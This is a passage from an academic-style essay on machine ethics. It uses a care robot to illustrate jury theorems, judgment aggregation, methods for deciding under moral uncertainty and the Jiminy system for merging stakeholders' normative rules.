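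Later versions of the theorem allow voters to differ in competence, as long as the average is above one half, and allow some influence between them. The amount of harmless influence depends on their competence. Suppose each adviser would be right 70 per cent of the time alone, but copies a respected ethicist with probability r. When the ethicist is wrong, an adviser is right with probability 0.7 × (1−r), which is above one half only if r is below about 29 per cent. Above that, the majority of a large group repeats the ethicist's mistakes.

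### Shared upbringing and past errors

Upbringing can influence all advisers at once, even if none copies another. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) explains why such common causes are a problem for the theorem. Over many criminal trials, judges are probably right more often than wrong, so the competence assumption seems justified. But their votes are not independent, because misleading evidence in a trial tends to mislead all of them. Independence can be restored by considering a single trial and holding fixed everything that could affect more than one judge, such as the evidence and the discussion. But the evidence in that trial may be misleading, in which case each judge is probably wrong.

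A moral tradition can play the same role as the evidence. A tradition might guide people well on four moral questions in five, giving each adviser an 80 per cent chance of being right on those, and mislead them on the fifth, where the chance is only 20 per cent. Each adviser would then be right 68 per cent of the time on average. If their judgments were independent, the majority of a panel of 1,001 would almost never be wrong. Instead, the majority is almost always right on four questions in five and almost always wrong on the fifth, so no panel from this tradition, however large, can be right much more than 80 per cent of the time.

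Dietrich and List make a related point about courts and expert panels in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. The classical jury theorem requires the truth to be the latest common cause of the votes, but often the latest common cause is evidence that all the jurors have seen. Adding jurors then helps to establish what the evidence suggests, but cannot correct for misleading evidence.

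The operator would like to know whether the tradition misleads on patients' refusals. Dietrich argues that finding out whether voters are competent on a particular problem may be even harder than finding the correct answer. This is especially troubling in ethics because, while a hospital can compare the nurse's diagnoses with what later happened to her patients, no later event shows whether it was right to override a refusal.

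Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, whose defence of democracy Schamberger criticises, think the competence condition is modest because people need only do slightly better than a coin toss. But racist or sexist convictions may lead someone to judge a whole range of connected questions worse than chance. If slavery was wrong, the societies that upheld it for centuries made this kind of mistake, and polling a larger number of the people who benefited from it would not have helped.

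A defender of majorities can reply that the people with the best reasons to object to slavery had no vote. Goodin and Spiekermann hope that a wide franchise reduces bias by making voters more diverse. For the robot, this is a reason to include patients and people from different traditions on the panel, and a much weaker reason to enlarge a panel whose members all think alike. A more diverse panel is less help to patients with severe dementia, who cannot take part.

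### Which procedure finds the truth more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz use the jury theorem to compare the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Their example is a university department that should give a candidate a permanent post if and only if the candidate is good enough at both teaching and research. In the robot's case, p means that the patient is in serious danger, and q now means that such danger would justify overriding this patient's refusal. The robot ought to alert the doctor if and only if both are true.

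Suppose three advisers each judge two premises, and each judgment has a 0.7 probability of being right, independent of the others. The majority then has a 0.784 probability of being right about any given premise. Under the conclusion-based procedure, an adviser votes for the alert only if they accept both premises.

| True premises | Premise-based procedure accepts the alert | One adviser accepts both premises | Conclusion-based procedure accepts the alert |
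|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.784² ≈ 0.61 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 + 0.49³ ≈ 0.49 |
| Only one | 0.784 × 0.216 ≈ 0.17 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ ≈ 0.11 |
| Neither | 0.216² ≈ 0.05 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 3 × 0.09² × 0.91 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.02 |

Accepting the alert is correct only in the top row. The premise-based procedure accepts it more often in every row, so it misses fewer justified alerts and accepts more unjustified ones.

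If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, 1,000 cases would produce roughly these errors:

| | Missed alerts | Unjustified alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | 96 | 96 | 193 |
| Conclusion-based procedure | 129 | 63 | 191 |

The totals are almost the same, so the better procedure depends on which error is worse. The premise-based procedure is preferable if a missed alert is more than about 4 per cent worse than an unjustified one. If each premise is true in only one case in five, justified alerts are rare, and the premise-based procedure is preferable only if missing one is more than six times as bad as an unjustified alert. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how the choice should depend on how bad each error is.

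Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based procedure is usually more accurate when all errors count equally. The conclusion-based procedure can do better when voters are few and not very competent and the premises are seldom true, because it benefits when voters reach the right conclusion from mistaken judgments about the premises. For example, if the patient is safe but her refusal would not be binding in an emergency, an adviser who gets both questions wrong still correctly votes against the alert.

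If the group must be right for the right reasons, the premise-based procedure always has the advantage. It requires a majority to be right about each premise, and the two majorities can consist of different people, whereas the conclusion-based procedure requires most advisers to be right about both premises. In the example, the probability of being right for the right reasons is 0.61 under the premise-based procedure and 0.49 under the conclusion-based one, whichever premises are true. If each person's competence is between 50 and about 71 per cent, these probabilities approach 1 and 0 respectively as the group grows. This matters for a robot that has to explain its decisions or reuse the judgments for later patients.

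One weakness of the premise-based procedure is that its result can depend on how finely the group divides the question. Suppose one adviser thinks the patient has a dangerous infection, another thinks her heart is failing, and a third thinks she has neither problem. If they vote on whether she is in serious danger, they say yes by two to one. If they vote separately on the infection and the heart problem, they reject each by two to one and conclude that she is in no danger from either.

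### The metaethical dilemma

The calculations require q to have a correct answer but don't specify what makes it correct. Goodin and Spiekermann think the jury theorem could apply to politics under several accounts of moral correctness. Schamberger argues that each account they propose makes at least one of the theorem's conditions doubtful.

Moral realism seems the most natural partner for the theorem, since it holds that moral facts do not depend on what anyone believes. Schamberger's argument against this combination has four steps:

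1. If realism is true, moral facts do not differ from country to country or keep changing.
2. If legislators also met the theorem's conditions, large legislatures would nearly always be right, and so would nearly always agree.
3. Legislatures often disagree. Some have legalised same-sex marriage, active euthanasia or certain drugs, while others have refused to.
4. So if realism is true, legislators do not meet the conditions.

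The prediction in step 2 is strong, given the figures for 600 voters. If two legislatures were each right more than 99 per cent of the time, they would disagree on fewer than 2 per cent of the questions they both decided.

A realist can reply that the correct policy depends on local circumstances. Higher public spending may be right for a wealthy country in a slump and wrong for a heavily indebted one. Schamberger accepts this but doubts that it explains most disagreements. He imagines British and American legislators permanently swapping countries and seats. He conjectures that the British politicians would raise American spending on health care and education and shorten most prison sentences, even though American circumstances had not changed.

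The politicians in this thought experiment would take their upbringing with them, so the condition that fails may instead be independence, not competence. Schamberger allows for this, since his argument shows only that some condition fails.

Majorities can disagree often and still be useful as evidence of moral truth. Two legislatures that were each right 70 per cent of the time, independently, would disagree on 42 per cent of questions. Frequent disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that large majorities are almost infallible than against the claim that they are somewhat better than chance.

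Realists may also hope that democracies will agree as they mature. When Schamberger wrote, a growing number of countries allowed same-sex marriage, and no parliament had reversed its own decision to allow it. But he points out that many Western states had also moved towards restricting immigration and asylum, which he presumes most political philosophers would not regard as progress. Agreement can come from a shared mistake, so it supports realism only if there is another reason to think the countries are converging on the truth.

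The alternatives to realism make competence easier to achieve. According to conventionalism, a decision is correct if the community's prevailing values and norms recommend it. According to majoritarianism, it is correct if it is right from the point of view of most of the community. Legislators can learn about these norms and points of view from opinion polls and social scientists. However, many legislators vote according to their conscience, their party or their idea of the national interest, so they are not trying to give the answer that these theories count as correct. Schamberger concludes that one cannot expect them to be both competent and sincere in the sense the theorem requires.

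The robot's operator could partly avoid this problem by instead asking the advisers what the community's norms require. Under majoritarianism, the operator could also let everyone in the community vote. Each person would then only have to recognise what is correct from their own point of view, and there would be no representatives with other motives.

If the community's norms or the majority's view determine what is correct, as in these solutions, nobody can accept that a decision follows them and still call it morally wrong. A conventionalist in a tolerant country would have to regard a ban on same-sex marriage as correct in a country whose norms condemn such marriages. Schamberger leaves open one way to avoid this consequence, a form of realism in which moral facts are extremely sensitive to local conditions. Defenders of the jury theorem could adopt it, but they would have to give up the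 claim that their argument works on almost any view of morality.

### When idealised people settle the moral facts

Ideal-adviser theories hold that moral facts consist in what people would prefer if they were well informed, rational and impartial. Roderick Firth, for instance, proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. On such a theory, a real majority can be wrong because real people are ignorant and biased, though the ideal advisers cannot all be wrong together.

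Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, points out that these theories face their own aggregation problem if there is more than one ideal adviser. If the advisers rank the options differently, something has to determine which option is morally better. Adler combines their preferences rather than their judgments because, on these theories, the preferences create the moral facts that judgments about what is good only describe.

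The philosopher Michael Smith argues that this problem cannot arise, because fully rational people converge on desires that they can justify to one another. Adler replies that this depends on what counts as a justification. Sarah, for example, might set aside her own position in society and prefer much higher taxes because equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. An equally informed and impartial person with a different upbringing could prefer lower taxes. The conception of rationality common in economics requires only that each person's preferences be coherent, so both could be rational and still disagree.

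If the ideal advisers can disagree in every possible way about three or more options, Adler proves that very few options may be comparable. His theorem uses these conditions:

- If all the ideal advisers strictly prefer one option to another, it is morally better.
- If all of them think one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good.
- Every ideal adviser counts equally.
- The moral comparison of two options depends only on how the ideal advisers compare those two.

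The only rule that meets these conditions is that one option is at least as good as another if and only if every ideal adviser thinks so. Adler allows the moral ranking to be incomplete, so Arrow's theorem does not make this rule a dictatorship. If one ideal adviser strictly prefers the first of two options and another strictly prefers the second, neither option is better, and the two are not equally good. If idealised versions of the people in Condorcet's paradox still disagreed in this way about alerting the doctor, calling the family and waiting, there would be no fact about which of these acts was better, so a majority of real advisers could not discover one.

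Some disagreements may be impossible for ideal advisers, since it is hard to believe that any of them would prefer the torture of 100,000 babies to the torture of none. Majority voting can produce a coherent ranking when the possible disagreements are limited enough. But Adler also argues that the same pattern of preferences should produce the same moral ranking whatever the options are. So if ideal advisers can disagree in every way about some other set of options of the same size, the unanimity requirement applies to both sets.

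One could instead drop the condition that a comparison between two options depends only on those two. The Borda rule, for example, gives each option points for its place in each ranking. Whether alerting the doctor was better than waiting could then depend on whether the robot was also able to call the family. Adler thinks this conflicts with how people ordinarily talk about moral comparisons, but allows that it may be worth accepting to avoid so much incomparability.

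The case for equal votes also differs on these theories. Adler gives the ideal advisers equal weight because their preferences make the moral facts what they are. If the preferences were only evidence of independent facts, some people might be better at detecting those facts and deserve more weight. A vote among the robot's real advisers can at most be evidence of what the ideal advisers would prefer. Even if the vote correctly indicated that 99 of 100 ideal advisers would prefer the alert, the alert would not be morally better than silence under Adler's rule if the last adviser strictly preferred silence.

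## Moral theories as voters within one reasoner

Suppose the operator must decide without advisers what the robot ought to do. She gives a credence, or degree of confidence, of one third to each of three outlooks. Each outlook combines a medical opinion with a moral one, and the three have the same judgment sets as the three original advisers.

The simplest way to turn credences into judgments is to accept every sentence with a credence above one half. Two of the three outlooks contain p, two contain p→Oa and two contain ¬Oa, so the operator has a credence of 2/3 in each of these sentences. She therefore accepts all three and contradicts herself, which shows that the inconsistency can arise without a vote.

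The philosopher Henry Kyburg described a similar difficulty, the lottery paradox, in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Someone who accepts every sentence that is at least 99 per cent probable will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. Each of these sentences is probable, but they cannot all be true. The operator could avoid her contradiction by accepting only sentences with a credence above two thirds, as under a supermajority rule, but no threshold below 1 is high enough for every lottery.

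She could also give up accepting sentences and keep only her credences, which do not conflict. But then she could no longer infer Oa from p and p→Oa, because her credence that both are true is only 1/3. If the patient's daughter asked why the robot had stayed silent, the operator could say how probable each reason was, but could not name one that she herself accepted. Credences also don't settle what to do, since a one-third chance that the robot ought to call may justify calling if a missed emergency is much worse than an unwanted visit.

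### One decision, several methods

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what a rational and morally conscientious person would choose, given her credences in different moral theories. They treat the theories like voters and the credences like voting weights. They use "choiceworthiness" to mean the strength of the reasons for an act, according to a theory.

To compare the main proposals, suppose the operator now knows how ill the patient is and is unsure only about morality. The robot can alert the doctor, call the family or wait. An autonomy theory puts the patient's refusal first, a welfare theory puts her health first, and a family theory leaves such decisions to her relatives. The table gives invented values for choiceworthiness.

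| | Credence | Alert the doctor | Call the family | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy theory | 40% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Welfare theory | 35% | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Family theory | 25% | 6 | 10 | 0 |

The easiest method is to follow the most credible theory. The operator finds the autonomy theory most credible, so she needs to know only what it recommends, and the robot waits. For fixed credences, this method is a dictatorship in the sense of Arrow's theorem. The result also depends on how she counts theories. If she distinguishes two versions of the autonomy theory and gives each a credence of 20 per cent, the welfare theory becomes the most credible, and the robot alerts the doctor.

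Choosing the act most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, because both versions still recommend waiting. But it ignores everything below the top of each ranking. Waiting is the worst act according to theories in which she has 60 per cent of her credence, whereas calling the family is best or second best according to all three. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a judge is certain that ordering a retrial is at least the second-best option. They think this certainty should outweigh a slightly higher chance that another verdict is best.

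### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

This method multiplies an act's value under each theory by the credence in that theory, adds the results and chooses the act with the highest total:

- Alert the doctor: 0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.25 × 6 = 12
- Call the family: 0.4 × 6 + 0.35 × 18 + 0.25 × 10 = 11.2
- Wait: 0.4 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 4

The robot alerts the doctor. MacAskill and colleagues defend the method as the default because it treats moral uncertainty the way standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts.

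This method requires every theory to give amounts on a common scale. Dividing all the welfare theory's values by three changes nothing within that theory, because the differences between the acts keep the same proportions. But the totals become 5, 7 and 4, so the robot calls the family instead.

Finding the right exchange rate between theories can be hard even when they are closely related. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Suppose well-being is measured in years of life, and the prioritarian adds up the square roots of these years. Both theories imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so one might set the value of saving one person equal on both. But the exchange rate then depends on the person's age. For someone aged 16 who would gain nine years,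 the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so the rate is 9 to 1. For someone aged 64 who would gain the same nine years, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so the rate is about 17 to 1.

When there is no fact about the exchange rate, one can rescale the theories. Ted Lockhart proposed scaling them so that the best option has the same value under every theory, and so does the worst. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst option is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Under Lockhart's method, lying is as bad on the first theory as causing that agony is on the second, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a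 theory's values are spread over all the options. If one applies either method to the robot's three acts, the factor of three disappears and the robot calls the family.

Without rescaling, a theory with very large values can dominate the decision. Suppose the operator gives 0.1 per cent credence to a theory that assigns −10,000 to alerting the doctor against a patient's wish and 0 to the other acts. This lowers the alert's total by 10 points and puts calling the family well ahead. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this problem fanaticism. A defender of the method can reply that a small chance of a terrible wrong should sometimes be decisive, but then the operator needs good grounds for the −10,000.

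### The Borda count

Some theories only rank acts. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. It treats murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt it makes sense to ask which gap is larger. For such theories they propose the Borda count. An act's score under a theory is the number of available acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The operator weights these scores by her credences and adds them up. Alerting the doctor gets −0.1, calling the family 0.5 and waiting −0.4, so the robot calls the family.

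Calling the family would also win a majority of credence against each of the other acts, but MacAskill and colleagues reject methods that always choose such a winner when there is one. All these methods can violate updating consistency, the condition that raising one's credence in a theory should not make the outcome worse according to that theory. In one of their cases, a military commander who has five moral views about four plans becomes more confident in a view that ranks the plans C, D, B, A from best to worst. Under a typical method of this kind, her choice changes from D to B, which that view ranks lower. Under the Borda count, her choice changes from A to D, which it ranks higher.

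The weakness of the Borda count is that its result depends on which acts are listed. Suppose the robot can also alert the doctor by a slower route, which every theory ranks just below the original alert. Nobody has a reason to choose the slower route, but with it on the list, the original alert scores 0.9 and calling the family scores 0.8, so the robot now alerts the doctor.

One remedy is to weight the acts, so that two versions of the same act don't count as two full options. If each way of alerting the doctor counts as half an option, calling the family wins again, by 0.5 to 0.4. But in *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney doubts that anyone can find a principled way to weight all possible options without absurd practical results.

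### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The autonomy theory would have 40 delegates, the welfare theory 35 and the family theory 25. If the delegates simply voted for their favourite acts, waiting would win with 40 votes.

Newberry and Ord want the delegates to look for a compromise, so they let them negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each act's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The act with the most votes then wins. Using the values in the table, the delegates can compare the lottery they would face without a deal with an agreement to call the family:

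| Delegates | Value of the lottery without a deal | Value of calling the family |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy theory | 5.5 | 6 |
| Welfare theory | 15 | 18 |
| Family theory | 4.6 | 10 |

All of them gain from the agreement, and they would still gain if one theory's values were multiplied by three. The parliament therefore needs no exchange rate between theories, but each delegate needs to know how much is at stake under their own theory.

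The result also depends on the rules of negotiation. If everyone else kept the agreement, the autonomy delegates could raise their expected value to 7.6 by voting to wait, so the agreement has to be binding. Newberry and Ord admit that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They also point out that separate votes on pairs of acts can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. Deciding everything in one session would avoid such inconsistencies, but it is impossible in practice.

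In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) replace the vote with a market. They imagine that each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the person's resources and may trade. In one example, Jane wants to give away her savings and is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is bad. If she splits the money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the effects cancel out, and the result has a value of 0 on both theories. Giving everything to a malaria-net charity has a value of 3 on both, so the representatives agree to do that.

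When several agreements are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the one that maximises the product of the representatives' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies the product by ten for every option, so the choice stays the same and a theory cannot dominate merely because its values are large. However, the method needs an outcome to fall back on if the representatives disagree. Jane can fall back on splitting her money, but a robot deciding whether to make a phone call cannot divide the call.

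| Method | Information needed from each theory | Robot's choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | Its best act, if it is the most credible | Wait | Depends on how one counts theories |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Amounts on a common scale | Alert the doctor | Exchange rates, extreme theories |
| Borda count | A ranking | Call the family | Depends on which acts are listed |
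| Parliament with binding deals | Amounts on the theory's own scale | Call the family | Depends on the rules of negotiation |

### Theories with different structures

The operator may also have credence in theories with different structures. One theory might only divide acts into permissible and forbidden, another might rank them, and a third might assign each an amount of value. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and adds other cases, such as theories with infinite values or several dimensions of value.

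One response is to add structure to the simpler theories, for example by turning a ranking into Borda scores and rescaling them to the same variance as the other theories' scores. Tarsney objects that this invents information. It also makes the outcome depend on irrelevant options. Suppose all theories agree that only 100 of a million options are any good. One theory treats the other 999,900 as equally bad, while the rest rank them in detail. Rescaling then gives that one theory about 58 times as much influence over the choice among the good options as another theory with the same credence.

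The opposite response is to ignore the additional structure, for example by considering only which acts each theory permits. Tarsney shows that this can be bad according to every theory. Suppose a reasoner finds three theories equally credible and faces three successive choices. In each choice, one option is worth 1 on two of the theories and 0 on the remaining one, while the other option is worth 0 on those two and 10 on the remaining one. A different theory favours the second option each time. Always choosing the option that two theories favour gives a total of 2 on each theory, whereas always choosing the other gives 10 on each.

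Tarsney prefers to combine similar theories first and then combine the results. In his example, a runaway truck driven by Carl, who is innocent, threatens five people. Betty can save them only by firing at the truck, which would kill Carl and destroy the priceless works of art on board.

| Theory | Credence | Fire | Do not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure has value | 30% | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure and beauty have value | 30% | −230 | −100 |
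| One ought to kill innocent threats to save others | 25% | permissible | forbidden |
| One ought not to kill them | 15% | forbidden | permissible |

If Betty only counts permissions, firing wins with 55 per cent. If she first combines the two theories that give amounts, firing scores −78 and not firing −60, so the two theories' combined 60 per cent counts against firing. Adding the last theory brings the total against firing to 75 per cent, so she does not fire.

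This uses the available amounts without inventing any for the other theories. But the final step still discards information, because it would give the combined theories 60 per cent however large the difference between the two scores was.

The procedure can also violate updating consistency. Suppose a theory with credence 4/9 ranks act A above B and B above C. Two other theories, whose values are comparable with each other, assign A, B and C values of 20, 10, 0 (credence 2/9) and 0, 10, 20 (credence 3/9). Together these two favour C, and their combined credence of 5/9 outweighs the first theory, so C wins. If the reasoner then rejects the theory that values A at 20, the remaining credences become 4/7 and 3/7, and A wins. Tarsney replies that the plausible versions of the other two approaches have the same defect once they have to handle factual as well as moral uncertainty. He therefore calls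 his own approach only the "least bad" of the three.

### When context changes the weights

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a theory's weight should also depend on how reliably a machine can apply it in the given situation. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin, another contains an unconscious patient, and the robot can deal with the fire in only one of them.

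In their model, a contextual feature gives each combination of act and theory a number above 0 and at most 1. A low number means the context makes the theory's evaluation of that act less trustworthy. In one version, the robot multiplies these numbers by its original credences and rescales the results so that the weights for each act add up to 1. The same theory can therefore have different weights for different acts.

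FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows established rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere. The robot predicts that the blockade will last and that the insulin will save many lives, so both theories favour the left room. But it has little computing power, so every evaluation based on calculation gets a reliability of only 0.1. The two-level theory's evaluation of the right room gets the maximum reliability of 1 because it rests on a simple rule to save lives.

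| | Weight, left | Value, left | Weight, right | Value, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the right room, although both theories favour the left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, with theories in place of people. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible whenever two conditions hold. First, the context can produce any set of weights for each act. Second, the aggregation method can rank a worse act above a better one if the worse act's value under one theory exceeds the better act's value under another, as the right room's 3 exceeds the left room's 1 here. Expected choiceworthiness meets the second condition.

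They explain the reversal as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. They compare it with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in most of the largest departments. Women's overall rate was lower because they applied more often to departments that admitted few of their applicants. In the robot's case, the theory with low values gets most of the weight for the left room, and the theory with high values gets most of the weight for the right room.

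Szabo and Modgil conclude that violating the principle need not be a problem. The comparison with Berkeley explains how the reversal arises, but it doesn't show that the robot should follow the total. To find out whether departments were treating women worse, one would look at the departmental rates, and the equivalent figures for the robot both favour the left room.

The reversal also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Adding 1 to both of act utilitarianism's values leaves the difference between the rooms unchanged, but the left room then wins by 2.80 to 2.74. If the weights were the same for both acts, the addition would not affect which room wins. Szabo and Modgil's method therefore requires a common zero point as well as an exchange rate between theories. If the forecast about the blockade is unreliable, it would be simpler to lower the estimated value of the insulin, and the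 theories themselves might then favour the patient.

Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in this way or that machines should. Their more general point is plausible, since a theory may be correct in principle and still a poor guide for a machine that cannot predict consequences.

### Where the comparison with voters fails

MacAskill and colleagues observe that "one cannot be unfair to a theory". When there is no fact about how the values of different theories compare, they give the theories equal influence, but only to avoid bias. If there is such a fact and little is at stake according to a theory, that theory should have little influence on the decision.

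One of Newberry and Ord's arguments for their lottery is that it prevents a "tyranny of the majority". This argument is weaker for theories than for citizens, who can complain of unfairness if they are in a minority and every decision goes against them. A theory with 10 per cent credence should be taken into account because it may be true, not because outvoting it every time would be unfair to it.

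An operator who becomes convinced that a cruel theory is false can also give it zero weight, whereas a democracy cannot take away a citizen's vote because his moral views are mistaken. Her procedure therefore only has to work for the theories she still finds credible, rather than for every possible theory.

This freedom is more limited when credences represent people. Szabo and Modgil use them as a proxy for the share of a group that favours each theory. If a weight of 10 per cent stands for one family in ten, an operator who sets it to zero excludes those families from the decision as well as changing her mind about morality.

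## Machines that combine moral rules and verdicts

When a machine has to act on the moral views of real people, its designers must first decide what to collect from them. Some designs collect general rules, such as "if the patient is in serious danger, alert the doctor", and work out what those rules jointly require. Others collect verdicts on particular cases.

### Merging rule systems

A normative system is the set of rules that one stakeholder wants the machine to follow. The simplest way to merge several systems is to put all their rules into one set. Suppose the family's only rule is that the care robot ought to alert the doctor if the patient is in serious danger, and the clinic's only rule is that chest pain with breathlessness counts as serious danger. When the robot notices both symptoms, the merged system requires it to alert the doctor. Neither system requires this on its own,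 because the family has not defined serious danger and the clinic has not specified how to respond to it.

The clinic's rule is constitutive (it classifies a situation), while the family's rule is regulative (it creates a duty). *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) applies the same distinction to a company that makes smart speakers. One of the company's own rules is that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. The law requires companies doing business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation. This company's duty to comply follows only from the two rules together.

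Merging stakeholders' rules can produce duties that don't follow from any one stakeholder's rules, and a vote on conclusions would miss these duties. Merging therefore resembles a premise-based procedure, and it has the same risk of producing a conclusion that every stakeholder rejects. But merging ignores how many stakeholders submit a rule, so a rule from ten stakeholders appears once in the merged set, just like a rule from one.

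Merged rules can also contradict one another. One remedy, used in constrained input/output logic, is to find the largest sets of rules whose duties are consistent. Even a single stakeholder's rules may need this remedy. The user of the smart speaker wants data-collecting devices to protect privacy, but also wants any device that discovers a grave danger to society to report it. If a recording reveals such a danger, the two duties conflict, and each belongs to a different largest consistent set. Accepting only what all these sets have in common gives up completeness, and choosing one set requires a reason from outside the rules.

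### Arguments in the smart home

Liao and colleagues look for that reason in the arguments behind the rules. Their system, Jiminy, is named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. It stores a normative system for each stakeholder in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that a machine may have to decide in real time, so stakeholders cannot simply send it their views by message.

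In the 2018 design, Liao and colleagues attached values to each rule. These are the rules for the smart home whose sensors have detected a teenager smoking marijuana:

| Stakeholder | Rule | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A child who smokes marijuana is behaving badly | Health |
| Family | If a child behaves badly, alert the parents | Responsibility |
| Family | If a child behaves badly and the parents know, do not alert the police | Autonomy |
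| Manufacturer | Do good to customers | Customers' good |
| Manufacturer | Obey the law | Legality |
| Manufacturer | To do good to customers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it | Privacy |
| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally | Health, legality |
| Law | If someone acts illegally, alert the police | Legality |

The child adds that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal. Together with what the sensors have observed, this gives five arguments:

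- A: The family's rules require the house to tell the parents, and therefore not to alert the police.
- B: The law's rules require the house to alert the police.
- C: The manufacturer's rules require the house not to alert the police.
- D: The child is smoking for a medical purpose, so the law's classification does not apply.
- E: The sensors show that the smoking is recreational.

In this theory, one argument attacks another if accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. A and B attack each other because their conclusions conflict, and so do B and C. D attacks B by blocking the step from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D by denying its premise.

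Jiminy then looks for sets of arguments that a reasoner can accept together. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and every argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by a member. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of a larger admissible set. Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every preferred extension, and D, which E attacks, belongs to none. The two preferred extensions are {B, E}, which supports calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which supports leaving the matter to the parents.

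If the sensors had revealed nothing about the purpose of the smoking, E would be missing. D would then eliminate B, and the only preferred extension would be {A, C, D}. The house would therefore not alert the police. A factual observation can thus determine whether there is a dilemma.

When E is present, Liao and colleagues use a ranking of values to choose between the two extensions. The ranking, from most to least important, is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good and health. The extension {B, E} promotes legality and health, while {A, C, E} promotes health and the other four values.

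Sets of values can be compared in more than one way. Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains a value at least as important. The values behind {B, E} meet this condition because they include legality, the most important value. The values behind {A, C, E} do not, because none of them is as important as legality. The house therefore alerts the police. Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that is no more important than any value in the first. Both sets contain health, the least important value, so each is at least as good as the other and the tie remains.

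The democratic principle does not count stakeholders. The family and the manufacturer both oppose calling the police, yet the law prevails. Moving responsibility above legality would reverse the decision. In fact, only the value at the top matters in this case:

| Most important value | Result under the democratic principle |
|---|---|
| Legality | Alert the police |
| Responsibility, privacy, autonomy or customers' good | Leave it to the parents |
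| Health | Tie, because both extensions promote it |

The arguments show what the dispute is about, but it is settled by a ranking that Liao and colleagues assume someone has already supplied. The stakeholders disagree largely about how to rank legality against privacy and family autonomy, so whoever supplies the ranking decides most of the moral question. The design gives up the independence condition of the impossibility theorems, since an argument about why the child is smoking can change the verdict on the police.

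### Jiminy without a fixed ranking

In the 2023 version, Liao and colleagues drop the ranking of values and reject any global ordering of stakeholders, purposes or values, because people may not agree on one. They compare the stakeholders to autonomous countries under international law. The new design ranks kinds of argument instead. Observed facts take priority over classifications, and both take priority over duties. Permissions also take priority over duties, because they express exceptions.

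The machine searches for an agreement in up to four stages, stopping when no conflict between duties remains:

1. It evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately and checks whether the duties they lead to conflict.
2. It puts all the arguments together, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It merges the normative systems, which can create new arguments from several stakeholders' rules.
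4. It applies rules of its own about which stakeholder takes precedence in which context.

The main example changes from a smart home to a smart speaker that collects data and is made by a company registered in Norway. The speaker has recorded evidence of a danger that could kill many people. Legal rules require it to comply with the law in general, the user's rules require it to protect privacy or report the danger, and the manufacturer's rules require it to collect data without permission. The example treats privacy as an objection to reporting, but not the reverse, so the user's own arguments favour privacy. The stakeholders' duties conflict, and the search moves to the second stage.

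Working through the definitions with preferred extensions gives these results:

| Stage | Duties that can stand together |
|---|---|
| Arguments together | Protect privacy |
| | Report the danger and collect data without permission |
| Rules merged | Protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the danger |
| | Report the danger and collect data without permission |

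The merger creates the duty to comply with the GDPR, which counts against collecting data without permission. This removes an obstacle to the law's general duty of compliance and makes a third position possible, but the machine still has not reached a decision.

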